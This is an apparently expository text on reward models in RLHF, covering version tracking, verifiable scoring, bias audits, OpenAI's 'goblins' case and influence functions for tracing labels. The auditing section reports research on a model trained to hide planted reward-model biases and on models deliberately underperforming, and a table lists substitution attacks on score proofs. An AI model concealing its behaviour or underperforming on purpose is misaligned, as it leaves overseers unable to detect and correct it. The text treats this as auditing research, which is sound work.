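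Two versions with identical verdicts can still produce different chatbots, because the sizes of the gaps also matter in training. If a new version widens the aspirin gap from 0.85 to 0.95, its verdict stays the same, but with a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of giving answer A rise by a factor of 2.7. The comparison should therefore list large changes in the gaps as well as flipped verdicts.

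### Keeping track of versions

Llama 2 shows why a developer may need many versions of a reward model. Meta collected human preferences in weekly batches, eventually more than 1.4 million comparisons, and retrained its reward models as the data grew. Each improved chatbot produced different kinds of answers from the last, and a reward model that had not been trained on such answers could quickly become inaccurate. Meta therefore collected new comparisons using the latest chatbot before each round of tuning. It also set aside 1,000 examples from each batch for testing.

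The names RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5 in *Llama 2* refer to the chatbots, which Meta trained using the best reward model available at the time. Meta compared the chatbots by scoring them with its latest reward models, instead of using scores from different periods. When one reward model scores two chatbots on the same prompts, the offsets cancel in the difference between their average scores. Meta also used GPT-4 as a judge, because its own reward models might have favoured its own chatbots.

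RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems, even though the chatbots were improving overall. Meta attributed this to training each version only on answers from the one before, so it began including the best answers from all earlier versions.

A company with this many versions has to record which reward model trained which chatbot, since withdrawing a reward model doesn't remove what a chatbot has already learned from it. Many developers use a model registry, a database that lists each version with its files, settings and current status. The aspirin company's entry should include separate hashes for the weights, training data, guideline and reward code, because the hash of the weights stays the same when someone changes only the code.

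A digital signature adds evidence about who released a file. The developer signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. The signature doesn't show that the model is good, and it stops being reliable evidence of who released the file if someone steals the private key.

A more detailed format comes from Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engine*, a Huawei system for judging office work by AI agents. Its rewards are lists of criteria, each linked to a test that someone can rerun. For a weekly report, one test might recalculate a completion rate from the source data and record "expected 78%, observed 92%: fail". The system stores each version of the reward in a RewardPack, which contains:

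- a version identifier and hash, with the parent version it came from
- the criteria and tests that changed, and the reason for choosing this version
- the test bound to each criterion, with its inputs and procedure
- a repair ledger of test cases, their correct labels and whether each version agreed with them.

The ledger accepts a repair only if the reward still matches every label it matched before, matches at least one label it had missed, and leaves no case undecided. It also keeps the reward fixed while the agent is working, so the agent can't appear to improve merely because the reward changed.

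This rule would reject the new version because of its 33 negative flips on the 1,000 frozen pairs, however valuable its 37 gains were. The rule suits a list of criteria, where someone can fix one test without changing the others. Retraining a neural network changes many verdicts at once, so a company that allowed no negative flips might never release another version. The company could apply the rule only to a small set of critical pairs, such as those about bleeding.

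Feng and colleagues point out that the rule protects wrong labels as firmly as correct ones. Language models supply the labels in their ledger, and the researchers did not measure their accuracy. The rule also covers only the cases in the ledger, and the system does not have to follow it when making larger changes between rounds of work.

### Proving which version produced a score

Hashes and signatures work for people who can obtain the file, but a customer who pays for scores over the internet can't check the weights. Zhang and Yang note that a fixed, dated name for a commercial model does not guarantee that its weights are frozen. A provider could also advertise an expensive reward model and use a cheaper one.

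VRMaaS, short for verifiable reward-model-as-a-service, lets an auditor check that a score came from a registered version of a reward model. Liao and colleagues imagine a marketplace that pays workers according to the scores their answers receive. The reward model's provider first registers a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which fixes the weights without publishing them. The provider can then supply a mathematical proof with each score that the registered model produced that score. An auditor can check the proof without having the full set of weights or running the model.

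The proof ties the score to one request, the registered weights, the number format, the checking software and the order of the calculation steps. The request identifier includes hashes of the prompt and response and a random number used only once. If the provider changes the weights, the number format or the checking software, it has to issue a new version identifier. Old proofs remain valid under the old version identifiers, so an auditor can still check which version produced an old score.

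Liao and colleagues compared a reduced form of VRMaaS with an ordinary proof that a neural network had performed a calculation. On two small models, the ordinary proof still passed after each of six substitutions, while the reduced VRMaaS rejected all six.

| What the attacker substitutes | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Request identifier | One worker gets the score for another's answer |
| Configuration | The provider uses a less precise number format than agreed |
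| Model commitment | The provider passes off another model's score as the registered model's |
| Checking software | The auditor reads the proof under the wrong rules |
| Order of proof steps | The proof no longer matches the declared calculation |
| An old result | The provider presents an earlier score as new |

*Substitutions from Liao and colleagues, with consequences inferred from their marketplace example.*

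In tests at three model sizes, the full system accepted valid results and rejected every attack. But the proofs cover only the quantised models, and the original model might have scored the other answer higher.

Producing a proof took between 49.8 and 206.1 seconds on a machine with one high-end graphics processor, and checking it took between 1.94 and 5.11 seconds. The production times come from only one to five runs per setting. At 206.1 seconds each, proofs for 1,000 scores would take about 57 hours on one such machine. This may be acceptable for a payment dispute or an audit, but is far too slow to prove every score used in training a chatbot. The provider can return a score immediately and supply the proof later, before anyone acts on the score.

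The proof begins after software has turned the text into numbers, so it doesn't show that those numbers came from the prompt and response named in the request. A proof about a score made for an auditor today also doesn't show which reward model trained the chatbot two years ago.

VRMaaS also does not show that a reward model is well trained or fair, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. Even if all ten aspirin annotators had misread the guideline, the proof that the registered model scored answer A higher would still be valid.

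## What an audit of a reward model can show

Checking whether a reward model is well trained requires an audit, which is a structured examination of what the model rewards and whether that matches its developer's claims. For the aspirin company's model, an auditor could ask whether the scores agree with annotators' labels, which features of an answer raise its score, or whether the company has described the model accurately. A model's scores may match the annotators' labels on nearly every pair even if the model rewards something that isn't in the guideline.

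| What the auditor asks | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Do the scores agree with people's labels? | Scores for a set of pairs, and labels that the company kept out of training |
| Which features raise the score? | Scores for answers that the auditor writes or alters; for some methods, the weights as well |
| Does the model match the company's claims? | Claims precise enough to test, the annotation guideline, and results on agreement and features |

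Chatting with the finished assistant is a poor substitute for testing the reward model directly, because the assistant's answers also depend on the reference model, the penalty coefficient and any later training. An auditor who can submit text and receive scores can do much of the audit without the weights. But the company then sees the test questions, and the auditor has to take its word that the training data contained none of them.

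### Agreement with labels

To measure agreement, an auditor counts the pairs on which the model scores the annotator's choice higher. The best possible result may be well below 100%. Suppose that annotators split 70 to 30 on every pair and the test set holds one annotator's label for each. A model that always sides with the majority matches about 70% of the labels, and no model can reliably do better. Two randomly chosen annotators would agree on only 58% of the pairs. A company could therefore truthfully say that its model agrees with annotators more often than they agree with one another, even if the model has learned only which answer is more popular.

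Public benchmarks let auditors compare reward models on the same test. RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the RewardBench leaderboard, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them questions from real chatbot users. In five of its six subjects, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on the original.

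The sixth subject, called ties, covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose a model scores "red" at 3.0, "green" at 2.0 and "brown" at 1.5. Both rainbow colours beat the wrong answer, but the gap between "red" and "green" is twice the gap between "green" and "brown". A policy trained on these scores would have a stronger incentive to say "red" instead of "green" than to say "green" instead of "brown". The benchmark therefore also checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

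The highest-scoring model in the paper, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, averaged 84.1. It scored 98.4 on staying on topic but only 66.3 on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter. The second-placed model scored higher on factuality (87.2 to 84.6), which might matter more than the average to a company that gives health advice.

Most of the labels in RewardBench 2 are not annotators' preferences. For factuality, two language models judged each response separately, and the researchers kept the responses on which the models agreed, then spot-checked examples. A program checked whether responses followed precise instructions. If both judge models had learned the same outdated advice about aspirin, the benchmark could mark the wrong answer as correct. A high score therefore can't show that a reward model reflects its own annotators' preferences.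 The aspirin company needs held-out labels from the annotators who labelled its data to test that.

A benchmark score also predicts a reward model's performance better in some uses than in others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other tests. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked. The researchers also used 17 reward models to train chatbots. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good chatbots. But results dropped sharply when the reward model and the chatbot came from different base models or when their training prompts differed, even if the reward model had a top score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a similar weakness in the original RewardBench, where higher scores among top models went with worse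 results after training.

Malik and colleagues published their paper on RewardBench 2 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests judges on the benchmark but leaves out the ties, because its judges must choose one best response. Two published averages for RewardBench 2 may therefore cover different questions.

### Changing one feature at a time

A reward model's agreement with human judgments doesn't show why it scores one answer higher than another. If the more accurate answers in a test also tend to be longer, a model that rewards length will appear to reward accuracy.

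A paired test isolates the effect of a single feature on the score. The auditor copies an answer, changes one feature, and has the model score both versions for the same prompt, so that any offset for the prompt cancels out. Suppose that adding "leading cardiologists agree" to health answers raises their scores by 0.6 on average, and that adding a neutral sentence of the same length raises them by 0.4 (invented numbers). The appeal to authority then accounts for about 0.2, and the extra length for the rest. Without the neutral sentence as a control, the auditor would have attributed the whole 0.6 to the appeal to authority. Even 0.2 matters in training. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, it multiplies the odds of the altered answer by 7.4 at the optimum.

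An audit can also test a change that should affect the score. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes RM-Bench, a benchmark with 129 chat prompts in which the rejected response is a copy of the good one with factual errors inserted. The two responses are otherwise similar, so style gives a reward model little help in telling them apart.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models for social bias using paired texts and analysed five in depth. In one test, sentences about people at work differed only in the pronoun, which was male, female or neutral. Another test paired a stereotypical continuation of a short text with one that went against the stereotype. The leading models tended to score the anti-stereotypical continuation higher for race and religion, but the stereotypical one higher for gender and profession. These opposite tendencies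 cancelled out in the average, so a bias score near zero hid them.

Different tests for gender bias also gave conflicting results. Of the five models, the one that showed the least bias on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another. Scores on the RewardBench leaderboard were not a reliable guide either. Across 24 models, they had a correlation of 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes, but −0.37 with avoiding gender stereotypes. With so few models, the negative correlation could easily be due to chance, but it gives no reason to expect higher-scoring models to be better at avoiding gender stereotypes.

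Ghazaryan and Dönmez also show that the wording of a test can easily produce a false alarm. One of their datasets pairs a more pleasant situation with a less pleasant one. Of the five models, the one with the highest RewardBench score picked the pleasant situation only 41.7% of the time, worse than guessing. When they changed the prompt to ask for a pleasant situation, the figure rose to 69.3%. On matched pairs of everyday moral judgments, clearer instructions raised the same model's score from 39.4% to 99.6%. A reward model scores a response to a prompt, so an auditor who leaves the criterion out of the prompt may be measuring something other than that criterion.

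Auditors also need ideas about which features to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that generates explanations of a reward model's scores and filters them by testing altered responses. From 50 pairs of responses scored by a 7-billion-parameter model, it identified six suspected biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration, prestigious language and numerical statements of uncertainty. The researchers then had GPT-4o add these features to rejected responses without changing the substance, and trained three reward models on the altered pairs. All three became less biased on two benchmarks. This result supports the explanations, but the method could not identify biases involving features absent from the 50 pairs.

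### Scoring every possible word

Christian and colleagues had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer, so the search didn't depend on anyone's guess about what to test. When the question asked for the greatest thing ever, scores differed more among positive words than among negative ones, and the pattern reversed when it asked for the worst. So an auditor who asks only which health advice is best may miss distinctions among bad answers that would show up if the question asked for the worst.

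The models tend to give common words higher scores, which makes comparisons of single words harder to interpret. If "bleeding" outscores "haemorrhage", the model may be rewarding plain English, in line with the aspirin company's guideline, or it may be rewarding a more frequent word. An auditor could check by comparing other pairs of words that are equally plain but differ in frequency.

The low scores for words about minority groups are harder to dismiss. The smallest Gemma-based model gave "blacks" a score of −9.25, close to "killers" and "massacres" at −9.31 and far below "LOVE" at 4.56. It also gave "pathologist" −9.25, so a very low score doesn't always have an obvious social explanation. To look beyond single words, Christian and colleagues used a method that changes a longer answer token by token to raise or lower its score. They again found low scores for references to groups, including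 "Black people" and "Jews". This method needs the model's weights to work out which changes will move the score most.

All of these scores are for odd answers to an odd question. They are good leads, but paired tests on ordinary answers are needed to show whether chatbot users would notice the effect.

### Looking inside the model

Some developers build reward models that are meant to be easier to audit. One way is to give the model several outputs with names such as "helpfulness" or "verbosity", train each on ratings of that quality, and take a weighted sum of them. ArmoRM, one of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez analysed, combines several objectives in this way.

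A reward model's output may not measure the quality it is named after. To test a "safety" output fairly, an auditor needs pairs of answers that differ in safety and are otherwise as alike as possible. A poor result on ordinary preference pairs doesn't prove that the output fails to measure safety, because annotators may have chosen an answer for its clarity when both were equally safe. The auditor should also check that the "helpfulness" output doesn't predict the safety choices just as well, since two outputs with different names may measure the same thing.

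Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid fixing the names in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. The hope is that each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on about a billion tokens of web text and placed it halfway through a Llama model, discarding the layers above. Their reward model, SARM, then calculates

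score = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ,

where z is how strongly a feature is active in the response and w is the weight that training on preference labels has given it. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, there are 65,536 features, and at most 192 are active for any response.

The formula lets an auditor break a score into parts. Suppose the gap of 0.85 between the aspirin answers came from +0.70 for cautious wording, +0.30 for mentioning a doctor and −0.15 for medical detail (invented numbers). The auditor would learn that A scored higher mainly because of its cautious wording, which a single score would not show. The company could then lower the weight on cautious wording. In a case study, Zhang and colleagues changed the weights of some safety features, which changed the scores on the targeted safety data but had little effect on the original data.

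The feature names are the weak point. GPT-4o writes them after reading passages in which a feature is active, so "ethical considerations" is a language model's guess at what the passages have in common. The arithmetic is exact even when a name is wrong. SARM is a way to build a new reward model, so it can't explain the scores of one a company has already used. The loss of accuracy seems modest. A 4-billion-parameter SARM averaged 73.8 on RewardBench 2, slightly above an older 8-billion-parameter Skywork model at 73.1, though ten points below the leader.

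### Comparing the model with its labels

If an audit finds that a reward model favours some feature, the company will want to know whether the annotators favoured it too. To find out, it will need a description of the labels as well as the model.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, use a simple measure that would serve. For each feature in a sparse autoencoder, they calculate

separation = share of preferred responses with the feature − share of rejected responses with it.

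One way to build a reward model is to keep the 128 features most typical of preferred responses and the 128 most typical of rejected ones, then train a small network to turn them into a score. With about 1,000 labelled examples, this method matched or beat most of the larger reward models it was compared with. The list of features also describes what the annotators tended to choose.

An auditor could calculate the measure twice, once for the responses annotators preferred and once for those the reward model scored higher.

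| Share of responses that tell the user to see a doctor | Higher-placed response | Lower-placed response | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by annotators | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| Ranked by the reward model | 80% | 15% | 65 points |

The annotators favoured this advice, but the model rewards it far more strongly. If both separations had been 65 points, the auditor would look at the annotators or their guideline instead of the training. The auditor needs the labels to tell these cases apart. Even with the labels, the measure shows only an association. Annotators may have preferred answers that mention a doctor because those answers were also more accurate.

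### Testing auditors on planted biases

If an audit finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditor's methods may be weak. Researchers can test the methods by planting biases in a model and counting how many the auditor finds.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing contest that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They used a language model trained on 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, such as that they rate recipes more highly when the ingredients include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Further training taught the model to hide this. Teams of researchers then tried to discover what was wrong with it, and some failed even after tens of hours of work.

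Kocher and colleagues tried an automatic method on an open copy of that model. They ran the trained model and its base model on the same general text to see which tokens training had made more likely. With typical settings, the method covers the first 30 tokens of 1,000 passages and lists the 100 tokens that gained most at each position. The tokens on the most lists serve as clues to the model's biases. "AI" ranked first, "Kotlin" (a programming language with its own planted bias) fifth and "chocolate" eighth. A single pass found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases.

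That rate is impressive for a method that uses no information about the planted biases, but it measures how often the method finds a clue, not how often an auditor could identify the bias from it. Someone who has the list of biases can match "math" to the claim that reward models like responses reassuring users that mathematics is hard. An auditor without the list would have to work out the rule from that one word. The result also depends on the text used. Spanish or multilingual passages produced colour words, which pointed to a bias that applied only to Spanish responses.

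Detection rates vary widely with the task. Kocher and colleagues mention another contest in which auditors examined five models to find the two that were deliberately underperforming, and classified only one of the five correctly. Planted behaviour can be unrealistically easy to find if the training covers nothing else, so Kocher and colleagues also tested models whose training mixed in unrelated text.

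These results don't directly measure how well anyone can audit a reward model, because the contest used a language model that writes text, with claims about reward models planted in it. The automatic method relies on next-token probabilities, which a scalar reward model doesn't produce, so it would need adapting, although it could work on a generative judge.

The aspirin company could run a more direct test. It could alter some labels so that the response with a particular harmless feature always wins, train a reward model on them, and give the model to auditors who don't know what it changed. If it planted 20 biases this way and the auditors reported 15, of which 12 were planted, they would have found 60% of the planted biases. The other three reports might be false alarms or real biases from the original labels or the base model, and only further paired tests could show which.

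### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the fullest public account of a developer tracing a chatbot's habit back to a reward. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen several mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but both words were still rare enough that nobody was alarmed.

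The habit of mentioning goblins grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI checked which users were seeing the mentions. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including "Nerdy", which came with instructions to be playful and to treat the world as strange. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions. By those figures, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as any other response.

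The Nerdy instructions could explain some of this without any fault in the reward. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from the model's reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favouring the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

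This comparison is weaker than a paired test because an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. Removing only the mentions of goblins and scoring the answers again would show how much those words affected the score. The comparison also doesn't measure how large the advantage was, because the 76.2% is a share of datasets.

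OpenAI next asked why goblins also appeared in responses without the Nerdy instructions, where this reward didn't apply. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. The company concluded that the habit had transferred. It also described how the habit could feed itself: training rewards a playful answer that happens to contain a goblin, the model writes more such answers, and developers reuse some of them as examples for later models to imitate. A search of the example data for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

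OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the case doesn't show whether the habit would persist in a model trained entirely after the reward was removed.

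The investigation depended on data that outsiders could not access. Users could see the goblins, but OpenAI needed its usage data to connect them with Nerdy, and its training outputs and reward scores to connect them with the reward. The company has not said whether that reward came from a network trained on human labels, a language model following written instructions, or something else. Someone could check whether annotators had liked the goblins if the reward came from labels, but there may have been no annotators if a language model applied written instructions.

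### When is a rewarded feature a fault?

OpenAI writes that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be "harmless, even charming". Any annotator comparing two answers might reasonably have preferred the one with the goblin. The problem was how many goblins appeared across all the answers, which no single comparison could show. The scores didn't mark goblins as a mistake, so OpenAI had to decide how many were too many.

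Whatever the audit method, someone still has to decide whether a preference it finds is a fault. *RewardExplainer* lists numerical statements of uncertainty among its suspected biases. Rewarding made-up percentages is a problem, but a health guideline may well call for the chance of serious bleeding to be given as a number. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that four of their five models scored a stereotypical but relevant sentence above an irrelevant one in 87% to 95% of pairs. Their test counts the irrelevant sentence as the better choice, but a chatbot that gave irrelevant answers to avoid stereotypes would be useless, and they treat the result as a trade-off.

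Personal details raise the same difficulty, because some should change an answer and others shouldn't. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) addresses this with about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic information. It labels each pair by whether the difference affects what a correct response requires, under a policy written with domain experts. Changing the aspirin user's age from 65 to 45 may properly change the advice, but changing her surname shouldn't. A reward model's scores might shift by the same amount in both cases, so an auditor would need the policy to tell which shift is an error.

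Suppose an audit confirms that the aspirin company's model scores A above B by 0.85. If the company claims the model reflects its annotators, the result supports the claim, because seven of the ten preferred A. If the company claims its chatbot conveys the range of medical opinion, the reward model's 70% is accurate, but a chatbot trained with β = 0.1 would give nearly everyone answer A. If the company claims the model follows current clinical advice, the auditor has to look up that advice and may find it has changed since the annotators read it.

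## Challenging a reward model and correcting it

A challenge is a claim that one particular thing in the making or output of a reward model is wrong and that the company should correct it. The person bringing it needs standing, meaning a recognised reason to be heard on that point, such as having supplied the label or relied on the answer. A user who complains that a chatbot told her to start taking aspirin is objecting to an answer, and she may not know that a reward model exists. Her complaint can become a challenge once someone works out where the advice came from. An auditor studies the reward model whether or not anyone has objected to it, and an audit can supply evidence for a challenge.

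### What someone can challenge

An error in a reward model may come from a label, the guideline the labelers followed, the rule for combining labels, or the way the model generalizes to cases nobody judged.

| Target | Who could bring the challenge | What would settle it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label | The annotator, another qualified annotator, or the company's reviewers | The labelling log, the annotator's qualifications and reasons, and the guideline in force that day | Correct or remove the row for training, and keep the original on file |
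| The guideline | Annotators, professional bodies or patients' groups | A comparison of the guideline with the domain standard | Rewrite the guideline and relabel the pairs it affected |
| The aggregation rule | Annotators in the minority, or the people they represent | The individual labels, combined under each rule, and the purpose they were meant to serve | Combine the same labels differently and retrain |
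| The extension to new cases | Users who relied on an answer, or auditors | New judgments of the disputed case, and paired tests to find the cause | Label more cases of that kind, or override the score |

*Inferred from how developers build reward models. This is not an established procedure.*

The company should first score the answer that the user received. If the reward model gives it a low score, the fault probably lies elsewhere, for example in the chatbot's later training. (A legal right to an explanation might help her find the source, but an explanation doesn't change a score.)

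Whether a label is wrong depends on which of Coyne's roles the annotator was playing. Challenges to the aggregation rule need no new judgments if the company kept the individual labels. Challenges to the extension are the hardest to settle because every label may be correct. For example, some models give low scores to words for minority groups, even though the labels they were trained on may all be correct.

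### A valid objection that changes little

Suppose two of the seven votes for answer A came from one person who used two accounts and had no medical licence, which the job required. The company disqualifies this annotator and removes both votes. The count falls from 7–3 to 5–3, and the fitted gap falls from 0.85 to ln(5/3), or 0.51, so A still wins even though the objection was valid.

Users would barely notice the correction. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the optimal policy's share of A falls from 99.98% to 99.4%. If the company had stored only the majority label, "A beats B", the correction would not change the training data for this pair.

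The company should still remove the votes, because its file overstates how many qualified people judged the pair. It should also check everything else the annotator labelled. Many datasets have only one label per pair, and in those datasets disqualifying an annotator removes all the evidence for the verdict.

An invalid objection can also change the outcome. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes they could remove to change the top model on several leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, where the public compares chatbots' answers, removing 2 of 57,477 votes was enough. In both of those votes, the model then in second place had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. On MT-bench, which has 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes.

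These leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry formula to give each chatbot a single score, so the numbers don't apply to reward models, though the same reasoning does. The two votes were decisive and unusual, but a person may sincerely prefer a weaker chatbot's answer. A challenger who finds the votes that would change a result still needs a reason to remove them.

### Tracing a score to its labels

Leave-one-out retraining measures how much a label affected the reward model by removing the label and retraining. Testing every label in a dataset of 100,000 would take 100,000 training runs, which is impractical.

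Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. They come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply them to preference labels, using the formula

influence of label i on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ.

- f is whatever the investigator wants to explain, such as the gap between two answers or the loss on a set of trusted labels.
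- ∇f, the gradient of f, lists how fast f changes as each of the model's weights increases.
- ℓᵢ is the training loss on label i, and ∇ℓᵢ is its gradient.
- H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the trained weights. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the label's pull into an estimate of how far the weights would move.

The result is the rate at which f changes as label i receives more weight in training. Dividing this rate by the number of labels and reversing the sign estimates the effect on f of removing the label.

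The aspirin pair can be worked by hand if the gap is treated as the model's only weight. H is then 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and the gradient for a vote for A is −0.3. The influence of that vote on the gap is 0.3/0.21, or about 1.43, so removing one of the ten votes should lower the gap by about 0.14. The true figure is 0.15. A vote for B has an influence of −3.33, more than twice the size, because the model already scores A higher. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a formula for direct preference optimisation in which a label also has less influence the more firmly the policy already agrees with it.

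The estimate gets worse as more votes go.

| Votes for A removed | Votes left | True gap | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–3 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 5–3 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 3–3 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 2–3 | −0.41 | 0.13 |

*Invented example. The estimate adds up the effects of single votes.*

Removing five votes reverses the verdict, although the formula gives an estimate of six. The estimate is too high because the formula extrapolates linearly from the original model, while the true gap shrinks faster with each vote removed.

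The Hessian of a real reward model is far too large to invert, so researchers use approximations. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that the formula also assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which usually isn't the case for neural networks. Standard fixes make the calculation possible, but it then estimates something other than the leave-one-out effect. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes an alternative, unrolled differentiation, which follows a label's effect through every training step and so doesn't require training to reach a minimum. That would suit reward models, since developers often train them on only one pass through the data.

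Even exact retraining produces different models with different random seeds. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore treats the effect of removing data as a change in the range of models that training might produce. A company checking a disputed label should retrain several times with the label and several times without it, then compare the results.

Labels can also be redundant. If 50 annotators made the same mistake about bleeding, removing any one annotator's labels may barely change the score, even though all 50 sets together determine it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) warns that influence functions may miss such groups. The paper checks its own method by training 270 small language models with different groups of sentences removed, and says its computing budget did not allow this at a larger scale.

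### How well the estimates work on reward models

Min and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers in one test, and 4.17% to favour flattering answers in another. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each set and used influence functions to rank the labels by how much they harmed performance on trusted examples. A flipped label ranked as more harmful than an unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, compared with 50% for guessing.

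They also ranked the original labels. Of the 100 that looked most harmful, human reviewers judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. Of a random 100, the reviewers judged 13 wrong. The method is therefore a good way to choose labels for review, but deleting every label it flags would discard many sound judgments.

The ranking depends heavily on the trusted examples. For the length test, these were pairs in which the better answer was also concise, so the ranking measured harm by that standard. When Min and colleagues took the trusted examples from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, the 80% fell to 62%. They did not compare their estimates with exact influence, because computing it would be infeasible for a model of that size.

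Pruning has a weaker record. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 pairs of summaries. Removing the 10% that influence functions ranked most harmful and retraining raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. They also tried gradient similarity, a simpler method that leaves out the Hessian. The two methods largely agreed on the most harmful labels, but their agreement on the most helpful ones was close to chance. Removing the 30% that gradient similarity ranked most helpful made the reward model no better than guessing, while removing the 30% that influence functions ranked most helpful left its accuracy at about 56%. Gradient similarity was therefore better at finding the labels that the model depended on.

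In a larger test, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) searched about 155,000 human preference labels for those that seemed most useful for judging answers in science, mathematics and coding. Influence functions did worse than TRAK, another method of attributing a model's behaviour to its data. When the researchers kept only a small share of the labels, influence functions tended to select pairs in which annotators had preferred long answers. The researchers suggest that this taught the reward model to use length as a shortcut. Influence functions may therefore introduce length bias in some settings, even though they can expose it in others.

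Research on language models gives similar reasons for caution. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 2 on data that was about 8% harmful and looked for the examples behind its harmful answers. The best of three influence methods was 7.3% accurate, compared with 97.7% for simply matching the model's internal states. A match shows resemblance, though, and doesn't prove that the example caused the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues had more encouraging results with small language models. They trained models with and without sentences containing a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence methods could find those sentences. The highest-ranked examples were relevant on average, but some did not contain the fact or pattern.

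Someone challenging a reward model should therefore use influence scores to make a shortlist of labels, have people review it, and retrain without the disputed labels before claiming that those labels caused a score. Huang and colleagues do much the same for leaderboards. They estimate which votes matter, remove them and recalculate the ranking exactly, so every reversal they report is certain, although they may miss others.

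### Remedies and what they leave behind

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Annotators' time | The old scores, until the company retrains |
| Reweighting | A trusted set of examples, and repeated training to learn the weights | The disputed labels, with less effect after retraining |
| Retraining | A full training run and new tests | A new version that may score unrelated questions differently |
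| Unlearning | Less computing than retraining, but difficult checks | Possible traces of the removed labels |
| An overriding rule | Little at first, then upkeep | The fault itself, wherever the rule doesn't apply |
| Withdrawal | No reward model until there is a replacement | Every chatbot already trained on it |

*A general comparison. Actual costs depend on the model and the dataset.*

Reweighting multiplies each label's loss by a number. If the company gave half weight to the two doubtful aspirin votes instead of removing them, the count would in effect be 6–3 and the gap 0.69. Driss and colleagues learn these numbers automatically. They train a reward model, calculate how a small change in each label's weight would have changed the model's loss on a trusted set, adjust the weights and repeat. In one experiment, the loss on new science, mathematics and coding pairs fell from 0.663 to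 0.557. The unweighted model was only slightly better than one that gave every pair a 50% chance, which would have a loss of 0.693. Weights learned with a small model also improved models up to 14 times its size, so learning them takes less computation.

Whoever chooses the trusted set decides whose labels count. An annotator could lose most of her influence even if no one finds fault with any of her judgments. That may be acceptable if she was applying the company's taste on its behalf, but reweighting a representative panel towards the company's experts would take away the panel's authority.

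Unlearning means adjusting a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. One simple approach shifts the weights by the amount that the influence formula predicts, so it repeats the formula's errors. For the two aspirin votes, it would leave a gap of 0.56 instead of 0.51. The company would have to retrain a model without the data to find out how closely the adjusted model matches it.

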